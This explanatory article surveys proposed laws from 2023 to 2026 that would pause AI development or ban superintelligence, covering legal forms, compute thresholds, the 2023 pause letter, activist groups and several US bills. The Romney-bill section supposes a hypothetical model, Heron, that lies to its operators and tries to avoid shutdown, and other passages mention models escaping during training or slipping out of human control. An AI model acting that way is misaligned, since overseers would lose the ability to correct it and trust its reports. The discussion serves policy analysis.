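# Proposed laws to pause AI development or ban superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

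## What a legal pause or ban consists of, and how a proposal becomes law

Proposed laws to pause AI development or ban superintelligence would stop companies from building the most capable AI systems, temporarily or permanently. The proposals took their present form in March 2023, when an open letter called for laboratories to stop training their largest models for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if no pause came quickly. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, usually means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Supporters of a halt fear that people would lose control of such a system, or that someone would use it to kill vast numbers of people. Opponents argue that nobody can precisely define the limit or enforce it, and many in Washington add that a country that stops will lose ground to China. By early October 2026, legislators in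 the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but no government had enacted one.

### Five kinds of halt

Newspapers use "pause" and "ban" for at least five different legal instruments.

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt that ends on a set date, after a specified event, or when a later law lifts it. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop work on large AI data centers until Congress passed further laws.

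A prohibition, or ban, has no end date. It lifts only if the conditions stated in it are met or the legislature changes the law. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A conditional pause starts or ends when a condition written into the law is met, without another vote. The Sanders and Casar bill also contains one. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules.

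Prior approval, or licensing, means that a developer may not train or release a system until a regulator has approved it. In effect, it is a default ban that is lifted for one system at a time. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, developers would need federal approval before deploying each advanced system once the pause ended. Compulsory testing is a milder requirement. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. According to a summary of the bill on the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, it would require developers to join a federal evaluation program and disclose internal material such as code and training data.

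An official can use an emergency order to make a developer slow, suspend or shut down a system that was lawful until then. The Sanders and Casar bill would let a new Department of Artificial Intelligence order that dangerous systems be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Four of those five examples come from a single bill, so a headline about "the AI ban" is a poor guide to what a proposal would forbid.

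### The six parts of a halt

Whatever legal form a pause or ban takes, its drafter has to decide what it restricts and above what threshold, what event starts it, what event ends it, who enforces it and what the penalty is. Sanders's data center bill is short enough to illustrate all of these choices.

The object of a pause or ban is the activity that must stop. A law can restrict training, which would prevent a dangerous system from being built, but training takes place out of sight inside a company's computers. It can restrict release, which leaves the company free to build the system and use it internally. It can restrict a capability, such as designing a biological weapon, but someone then has to measure that capability. It can also restrict data centers, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. The data center bill would halt "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centers, but existing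 ones could keep running, so a company could still train new models in them.

The threshold determines what the law covers. A site counts as an AI data center under the bill if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The second test seems more useful to an inspector, because anyone can check a power rating, while courts would probably have to decide what "at scale" means. But the second test also covers some buildings that have little to do with AI.

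The halt would start on the day of enactment. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so work would stop at half-built sites as well as planned ones. Other laws might start a halt on a calendar date, after an official's finding or after an accident.

Ending the moratorium is much harder. Congress would first have to enact laws that secured federal review and approval of AI products before release, a share of the economic gains for workers, and terms for future data centers, including union jobs, no subsidies, no increase in consumers' electricity bills, and a local right to refuse construction. Even then, the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly terminated it. No official could declare the conditions met. But a majority in any later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, so they serve as a bargaining position. Hawley's bill uses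 a simpler device, a sunset clause, under which its evaluation program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, according to the tracking site LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

The Secretary of Energy would enforce the data center bill and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and carry out inspections. The Secretary of Commerce would block exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, in any country without comparable laws. The export ban is meant to address the objection that a halt in one country only moves the work to another.

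The bill contains no fine or prison term. Its text provides little penalty for a builder who breaks ground anyway, beyond letting the Secretary of Energy make future permits depend on compliance. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, provides for up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Laws aimed at AI models usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. Laws usually use compute thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

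Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just below the threshold in Hawley's bill, which the tracking site CongressDocket gives as more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer whose chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in a hundred days.

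Compute thresholds attract legislators for two reasons. The developer chooses N and D before training begins, so everyone can know in advance whether a run will cross the threshold, and very few organizations have 29,000 such chips to spare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes both points. Regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even deploying it. Governments therefore use compute as a proxy, and the burden falls on the few companies able to carry out frontier training runs, each perhaps once or twice a year.

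Training compute is not a very good proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect predictor of capability, and capability as an imperfect predictor of risk. It concludes that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A law that forbade all training above 10^26 operations would use a compute threshold in this way. The best defense of such a law is that a halt on training has to apply before the training happens, when there is no finished model to test. This defense does not apply to laws about release, because by then a regulator can examine the model itself.

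A fixed compute threshold can also become outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that regulation worldwide increasingly relies on such thresholds, and reports researcher Sara Hooker's objection that they may quickly become obsolete. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same capability from fewer operations, so the threshold no longer covers some models as capable as those it once covered. Hawley's bill would partly address this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition by rule, subject to congressional approval.

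### Superintelligence in a statute

Superintelligence has no equivalent number and no agreed test. A definition based on human performance across most fields leaves a court to decide which fields count, how many of them make "most", and whether the human is an ordinary adult or the best living specialist. Benchmarks measure particular skills and don't settle these questions. Some definitions also include the ability to overpower humanity. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

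The legal texts define superintelligence differently. Hawley's definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. An early version of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, but the version they unveiled had dropped "match." Drafters can avoid part of the problem of defining superintelligence by banning an activity that might lead to it. The most popular candidate is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Casar told reporters that the bill targets RSI, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

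Common Dreams reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. In U.S. federal documents after that date, "super intelligence" may just mean ordinary AI.

### The ladder from statement to law

Later sections place each proposal at one of eight stages. The first two are outside Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the other six.

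1. Public statement: an open letter or petition, with no legal text.
2. Model bill: a complete draft statute that an outside group has written in the hope that a legislator will introduce it.
3. Introduced bill: a member of the House or Senate files the text, and it normally goes to a committee. Nobody but a member can do this.
4. Committee hearing: witnesses testify and members question them.
5. Committee vote: at a meeting called a markup, members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on sending the bill to the full chamber.
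6. Floor vote: the full House or Senate votes.
7. Passage: both chambers agree to the same text.
8. Signature or veto: the President has ten days, Sundays excluded, to decide, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber.

A member of Congress can introduce a bill with little effort. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the few that get attention. Most bills are never acted on, according to Williams College Libraries' *How to Find U.S. Congressional Bills and Resolutions*. Hawley's evaluation bill and Sanders's data center bill both went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, so he decides whether either gets a hearing.

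A committee vote is much better evidence of support than a hearing. Committees hold hearings on general issues as well as particular bills, sometimes only to draw attention. They rarely schedule a markup, the meeting where they amend and vote on a bill, unless they expect a majority. Advocates' accounts can make this difference unclear. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wrote in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff that the Senate Judiciary Committee had "advanced" a licensing framework by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. A framework is an outline of a law, and "advanced" does not necessarily mean that the committee voted.

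The House uses a fast procedure to pass most of the bills that reach its floor, and this procedure requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. For other bills, majority leaders arrange a special rule, and a simple majority is enough. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. A bill to halt AI development could therefore fail without a final vote even if 55 senators supported it.

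Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it lapses, however far it has advanced. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill 102 days before that date, with midterm elections in between. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it has to go through every stage again from introduction.

State legislatures follow much the same steps, with a governor in place of the President. Congress can also preempt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject or forbids states to pass them.

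Unlike a bill, a treaty is negotiated and signed by governments, and each is bound only after ratifying it under its own constitution. In the United States, the President sends the treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the members present must consent, or 67 if all attend. That consent allows the President to ratify the treaty. The Senate does not ratify treaties itself, though people often say it does, as Arthur J. Rynearson explained in an oral history on the Senate's website. The Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, but the treaty does not lapse at the end of a Congress as a bill does. It stays before the Senate until the senators dispose of it or send it back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). A treaty to halt AI development would also need a way for each party to verify that the others were complying,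 since no country's subpoenas or inspectors have authority inside another without its agreement.

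## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

The campaign for a legal halt began as a request to companies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for "at least 6 months". OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

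Most AI work could have continued during the pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Companies could have kept selling their existing systems and researching smaller ones, and the pause would have affected only the few developers able to train larger ones.

No government could have enacted the letter's request as written. The letter clearly asked for a pause in training, not release, but its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", named a product instead of a measurable quantity. The institute suggested training compute as a proxy, but OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so other developers could only estimate the threshold. The pause was to last at least six months, with no condition for ending it. The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols strict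 enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it did not make finishing them a condition of resuming training. The letter proposed no enforcer or penalty and gave no deadline after which governments should take over. It is a public statement, the lowest rung on the ladder of stages.

The institute based its case for urgency partly on a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The institute said that point had come. It cited as precedents society's restraint on human cloning and on altering the human germline, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar is a good precedent for a voluntary pause among scientists, but a weaker one for companies with investors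 to satisfy and competitors a few months behind.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed, and had advised the institute's staff on the text. The total eventually passed 30,000, but it measures publicity more than expert opinion, since anyone could sign on the website and pranksters added some false names before the launch.

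Not every signatory wanted what the letter asked for. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told senators in May 2023 that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", according to the printed record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He preferred to delay deploying a system to very large numbers of people until someone outside the company had reviewed it.

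### What followed in 2023

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's main demand for a while by accident. But it promised nothing, and outsiders could not check its claim or distinguish a pause from the ordinary gap between two training runs. For that reason, the letter's request that the pause be verifiable mattered more than the pause's length.

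When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute (2023) published a complaint from its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, that companies acknowledged that a pause might be needed but would not say when or how one might happen. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had "if anything" sped up and were making vast investments in infrastructure for larger models.

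Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he counted the Senate's hearings among the results. The letter may have helped, but the hearing of 16 May would probably have happened without it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led that hearing, both opened it by talking about ChatGPT, and Hawley said that they could not have held it a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public.

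Hawley asked all three witnesses about the moratorium. Marcus narrowed his support to a pause on deployment, Altman rejected "a calendar-clock pause", and Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to stop this moving forward".

Licensing got much more support. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license, and asked whether an agency should be able to grant and revoke licenses for AI tools. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery would accept licenses for some tools but opposed a new agency. Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide what needs a license, though regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improved. He said he would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. Blumenthal warned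 that companies would "run circles around" the agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley thought the industry would capture the agency, and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

Even so, both men included licensing in the framework they announced on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body as the first of the framework's five pillars. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) records that the subcommittee had also heard from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 25 July. The senators took up the letter's concern but proposed licensing each system separately, while the letter would have held back every system above GPT-4, whatever its developer could show.

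A brief search found no bill that would have enacted the letter's moratorium, but the search did not cover Congress, other states or other countries, so one may exist. The closest match was a California resolution, AJR 6, which Assemblyman Bill Essayli introduced on 4 May 2023. Large parts of its text, given in full in CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023), repeat the letter almost word for word, including the reference to an "AI summer" that humanity could enjoy. The resolution urged the federal government to impose the six-month moratorium at once, without first seeking a voluntary pause.

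Even if both houses had adopted AJR 6, it would not have required any company to stop anything, because it only expressed the legislature's opinion. In his office's press release, *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), Assemblyman Bill Essayli overstated the resolution's scope by calling for a pause on "AI development" without mentioning its limit to systems above GPT-4. The Assembly referred the measure to a committee on 11 May, and it died there. Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *AJR 6* (2023), shows no votes.

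The same Assembly readily supported AI safety in general. In August 2023, it voted 74 to 0 to adopt a resolution with 70 sponsors that endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles (Plural Policy, *ACR 96*, 2023). These principles, which the letter cites in its opening lines, are broad guidelines that would not have delayed any product.

In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models, but OpenAI continued to release them.

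On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and Amodei. It did not call for a pause, which helps explain why heads of AI laboratories could sign it.

### Objections and replies

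Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms of AI systems, and others argued that the letter was sensationalist and promoted a science-fiction scenario over the damage AI was already doing. The institute had cited a paper she cowrote as its first piece of evidence. It replied that the two concerns don't exclude each other, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for federal action against misleading claims about AI. That support shows the institute cared about present harms, but not that the letter left enough attention for them.

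The May hearing is better evidence, and it favors the institute because it suggests the letter did not distract senators much from more immediate issues. Seven weeks after the letter appeared, they asked about elections, songwriters' copyright, local news, privacy and lost jobs. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

Altman saw no purpose in a six-month pause and asked Hawley, "Do we pause for another six?" He thought that whether training went ahead should depend on audits and safety standards, and expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and need to stop. The institute had already conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", though it hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate instead of racing. Altman's alternative also has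 a gap, because it leaves the company to decide when it has seen something worrying enough to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that six months was too short. He thought that making AI systems reliably share human aims might take decades, so he wanted an indefinite halt.

Others doubted that all the relevant developers would pause. Bill Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges. The institute answered that very few developers could train such models and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Tegmark added that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the United States had, because the Communist Party feared losing control to one of them. The argument that other countries could not catch up is reasonable for a six-month pause among a few laboratories, but it gets weaker with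 every extension.

### Would a pause cause a jump?

Some opponents argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous once it ended. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, argued in September 2023 that it would raise the chance of AI systems suddenly becoming far more capable. A pause on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the added chips and better algorithms in one enormous run. This unused capacity is usually called an overhang.

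A worked example shows how much depends on the length of the pause. Suppose that the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, as developers buy more and better chips, and that better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. After a pause of T years, the first unrestricted run could be larger than the last permitted one by a factor of

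12^T

For six months that is about 3.5. For three years it is 1,728.

At the same growth rate, a developer that trains a new flagship model every two years already makes an increase by a factor of 144 with each model, so an extra factor of 3.5 is small by comparison. The argument is therefore weak against the letter's six-month pause and much stronger against a long pause.

Even after three years, though, the pause would not have produced a more capable system than the world would otherwise have had by then. Without it, developers would have covered the same factor of 1,728 in several steps over the same three years. The pause would have removed those steps, so companies and regulators would have had no chance to find problems in the intermediate models while those problems were still small.

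It seems doubtful that chips and algorithms would improve as fast during the pause as before, which the full jump also requires. Companies would still need chips to serve their customers, but they would have less reason to buy enough for a giant training run that the law forbids. Researchers could still test ideas on small models, but some ideas fail at larger scale, and nobody would be allowed to test them there. If the two yearly factors fell by half, to 2 and 1.5, the jump after three years would be 27 instead of 1,728. Tegmark's own view supports his opponents on this point, though. He told Albergotti that current AI makes up for "incredibly lousy software" with far more hardware than it needs, which implies that algorithms could improve a lot during a pause.

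The argument also assumes that developers could use all the accumulated capacity at once and would be legally allowed to. Spending billions of dollars on a training run a thousand times larger than any the company had debugged would be reckless. A legislature could also raise the compute threshold in stages, or limit the supply of chips and data centers during the pause. The letter included no schedule for raising the threshold, and the objection is a good reason for any long moratorium to have one. A permanent ban would prevent the jump for as long as it held, but if it collapsed after ten years, the jump might be the largest of all.

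### PauseAI and Stop AI

By the letter's six-month anniversary, the Future of Life Institute had moved on to asking for audits, registration of large concentrations of computing hardware, and deployment licenses that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders's 2026 data center bill still quotes the original letter.

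Activists then took up the demand for a pause. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group also wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, but with conditions instead of a fixed length. Developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only once it had no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI wants governments rather than laboratories to act, and proposes an international agency and a treaty.

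PauseAI's proposal for a temporary halt addresses Altman's question about what happens after six months, but the halt could last indefinitely because no one knows how to guarantee the safety of a frontier model. Its supporters would say that the halt should last until someone does.

PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, the month it was founded. In November 2023 its members stood outside the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where governments signed a declaration that Meindertsma called a small first step. They went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in February 2024, and that May they held protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul. In December 2025 the proposal on PauseAI's website still asked for a conditional pause rather than a permanent ban, and the group remained active in 2026.

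Stop AI, which activists formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It does not propose letting development resume once a safety standard is met. Its methods are also more confrontational. Police arrested some members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, during the case against them, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event.

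Soon afterwards, one of Stop AI's leaders said that a cofounder, Sam Kirchner, had punched him in a dispute about the organization. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and alerted the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

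## US federal drafts that would halt a model until it is cleared, 2024 and 2025

The senators who discussed the six-month pause in 2023 were more interested in licensing. Three draft laws then proposed versions of that idea, each requiring less of developers than the one before. A model bill published by an advocacy group in spring 2024 would have required permits before training began. A bill introduced by five senators that December would have let an official refuse the release of a finished model. The bill Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would block only developers that did not cooperate with government testing.

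A hypothetical model, Heron, helps show how the three texts differ. It is a general-purpose model with 700 billion parameters. Its developer plans to train it on 40 trillion tokens and sell access to American customers. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, above every compute threshold in the three texts.

### A permit for every step

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit that pressed Congress for AI safety laws, wrote the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act*. It posted the draft in March 2024 on its web page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which linked the draft to an action plan by the firm Gladstone AI, and formally launched it on 9 April. In the center's *Release* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that Congress had to act because private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal fully with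 the risk.

The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, who publishes as Zvi, went through the text clause by clause. By his account, senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. The agency would sort AI systems into tiers:

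| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with less than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those trained with 10^24 or more that meet no higher tier's criteria | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | Those at or very near the frontier, or with a capability that could pose a major security risk | Get permits |
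| Extremely high concern | The agency defines them within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency writes within 30 months |

If a medium-tier system scored 80 percent on any benchmark listed in the bill, its developer would have to report the result and stop training, because the system would now count as high-concern. The 10^24 threshold is low enough that a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens reaches it. Zvi, who supports regulation, thought it should have been higher.

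Heron would start in the high tier because it is near the frontier. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and for deployment, so the bill would stop Heron before it was trained. The developer would have to apply again to add features missing from the training application, to expand the hardware substantially, or to open the model to a substantially different group of users.

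A panel of three randomly chosen human officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. If Heron's developer applied for the four permits one after another and every panel took the full 60 days, the decisions alone would take 240 days. Some of that time could overlap with building and training, so the delay might be much shorter. Zvi noted that the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet its deadline.

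The panel would score each application on several factors. For training, these include how well the developer can explain why the intended capabilities are safe, whether it has a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop, and how it would keep the model from escaping during training. For deployment, they include evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, and a plan for shutting it down. The agency would set the standard for passing, so a developer could spend heavily on Heron without knowing what would get it released. Zvi thought clearer minimum requirements would reduce this problem.

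After a refusal, the developer could appeal to a board, which could consider the application afresh, and then to the courts. Training after a refusal would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without ever seeking a permit would be only a misdemeanor. A developer who expected a refusal would therefore have some reason not to apply.

### The model bill's emergency powers

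Heron could be shut down even with all its permits. According to Zvi, the President could declare an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, require safety precautions, restrict access to hardware, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. This resembles the government moratorium proposed in the 2023 letter, except that the President could start it without a new vote.

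Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without involving the President. He added that in an emergency declared by the President, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software and have guards remove people from buildings. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them.

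Neither Chilson nor Green-Lowe disputes that the administrator could act alone, but they disagree about how long. Green-Lowe's account fits with Zvi's: two months on the administrator's authority, up to a year on the President's, and longer only with Congress. Those checks are all political, and a developer that thought an emergency was bogus would probably have to obey an order before suing over it, since ignoring it would be a felony.

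Zvi disliked states of emergency but saw no good alternative. He asked whether a President who concluded that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe should wait for Congress to pass a law. This is a strong argument for giving somebody the power to order a shutdown, but a weaker one for letting an agency head halt an entire industry for two months, since an order against one system might be enough. Members of Congress took up the problem again in 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act.

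No member of Congress appears to have introduced the model bill. A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the bill, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a Politico Pro report that the bill had no sponsors at launch, and it still had none when Chilson wrote. The Center offered it from the start partly as a source of clauses that congressional offices could borrow, so some offices may have used it without sponsoring it.

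In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a revised version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which kept the emergency powers and required independent auditors to examine a model before the agency granted a deployment permit. The Center had little time to promote it. Green-Lowe warned in a public appeal that the Center would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. In June, *The moratorium fight continues*, published in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the Center had shut down for lack of funding.

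### Romney's bill: a power to refuse release

Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. His cosponsors were the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, the independent Angus King and the Republican Jerry Moran. The bill concerns the release of models and covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. It would not require permission to train a model.

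A model would be covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It would also have to be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that phrase excludes any model its developer has not yet released, so no model would be subject to review before release. The drafters should have specified that models meant for American users are included, though a court would presumably read the phrase that way.

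An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would carry out the reviews. An Under Secretary with national security experience would lead the Office, and the bill authorizes $50 million for it. The Office would have a year to design a standard evaluation, which each developer would then run on its own model. The evaluation would measure how much the model increased a person's ability to create one of the listed threats, compared with what that person could do without any covered frontier model. This baseline is well chosen, because comparing each new model with those already on sale could let the permitted risk rise a little with every release.

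Heron's developer could train the model without approval but would have to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Before releasing Heron, the developer would run the evaluation and send the results to the Under Secretary, who could then choose whether to open a review. A review could take up to 90 days, and the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment if Heron's safeguards against the listed threats were insufficient. The developer would receive notice of a refusal and an explanation within another five days.

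The bill does not expressly make a developer wait for that decision. It requires an evaluation and a notice before deployment, and it forbids anyone to deploy a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. A developer that sent its notice on Monday and released Heron on Tuesday would seem to break neither rule. Commerce could probably require a wait by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for these duties. Without such a regulation, Heron would be legal until an official refused it, and if the developer had published the weights, the copies could not be recalled after a refusal 90 days later.

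If Heron were refused clearance, its developer could improve the safeguards and request a new review, which the Office would have to prioritize and finish in 90 days. The developer could instead appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also have 90 days. Two full reviews and notices would take at most 190 days, plus any time the developer needed to improve the safeguards. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

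If the evaluators instead found no weapons risk but found that Heron lied to its operators and tried to avoid being shut down, the Under Secretary would have no clear ground for refusal, because the bill does not allow required testing for risks outside its list. Romney's bill would therefore do little about losing control of AI, which is what supporters of a superintelligence ban worry about most.

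The Future of Life Institute's guide for congressional staff lists S. 5616 among bills that a committee "advanced", which seems to be a mistake. The official text shows only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, both on 19 December. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney left the Senate at the same time.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill: testing without a pass mark

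Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) as forcing developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market. That is broadly right, but the bill's text would not require a model to pass the tests.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy needed for the testing, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. No one could deploy such a system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit. Romney's bill has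 the same figure as a maximum.

The program would cover more kinds of danger than Romney's Office. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes weaponization by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of human operators, and loss of control. It also includes significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market. The definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which almost every chatbot does sometimes. A definition this broad would be a poor basis for banning a model, but it does less harm in a program that collects data.

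Heron's developer would have to cooperate with the government from the time it took steps to begin a training run, but the bill would not stop the run or limit how the company used Heron internally. If the company refused, for example, to hand over the weights, it could not legally release Heron until it handed them over. If it cooperated and the testers found that Heron deceived its operators, the Department would send the company a formal report on the risks, but the company could still release Heron.

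The bill's strength depends largely on the word "participate", which it does not define. If participating means signing up and answering requests, Heron could go on sale almost at once. If it means completing the tests, the Department could hold Heron back for as long as testing took, and the bill sets no deadline. The duty would also apply from the day of enactment, although the program would not have to exist until 90 days later. A strict reading would therefore block every new release above the threshold until the program opened, a short moratorium that the sponsors probably did not intend.

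Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the Department no regulatory power and no new money, but called it de facto regulation that was certain to grow into actual regulation. The bill itself prepares for that by requiring the Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days of enactment, including licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware, and to update the plan every year after that.

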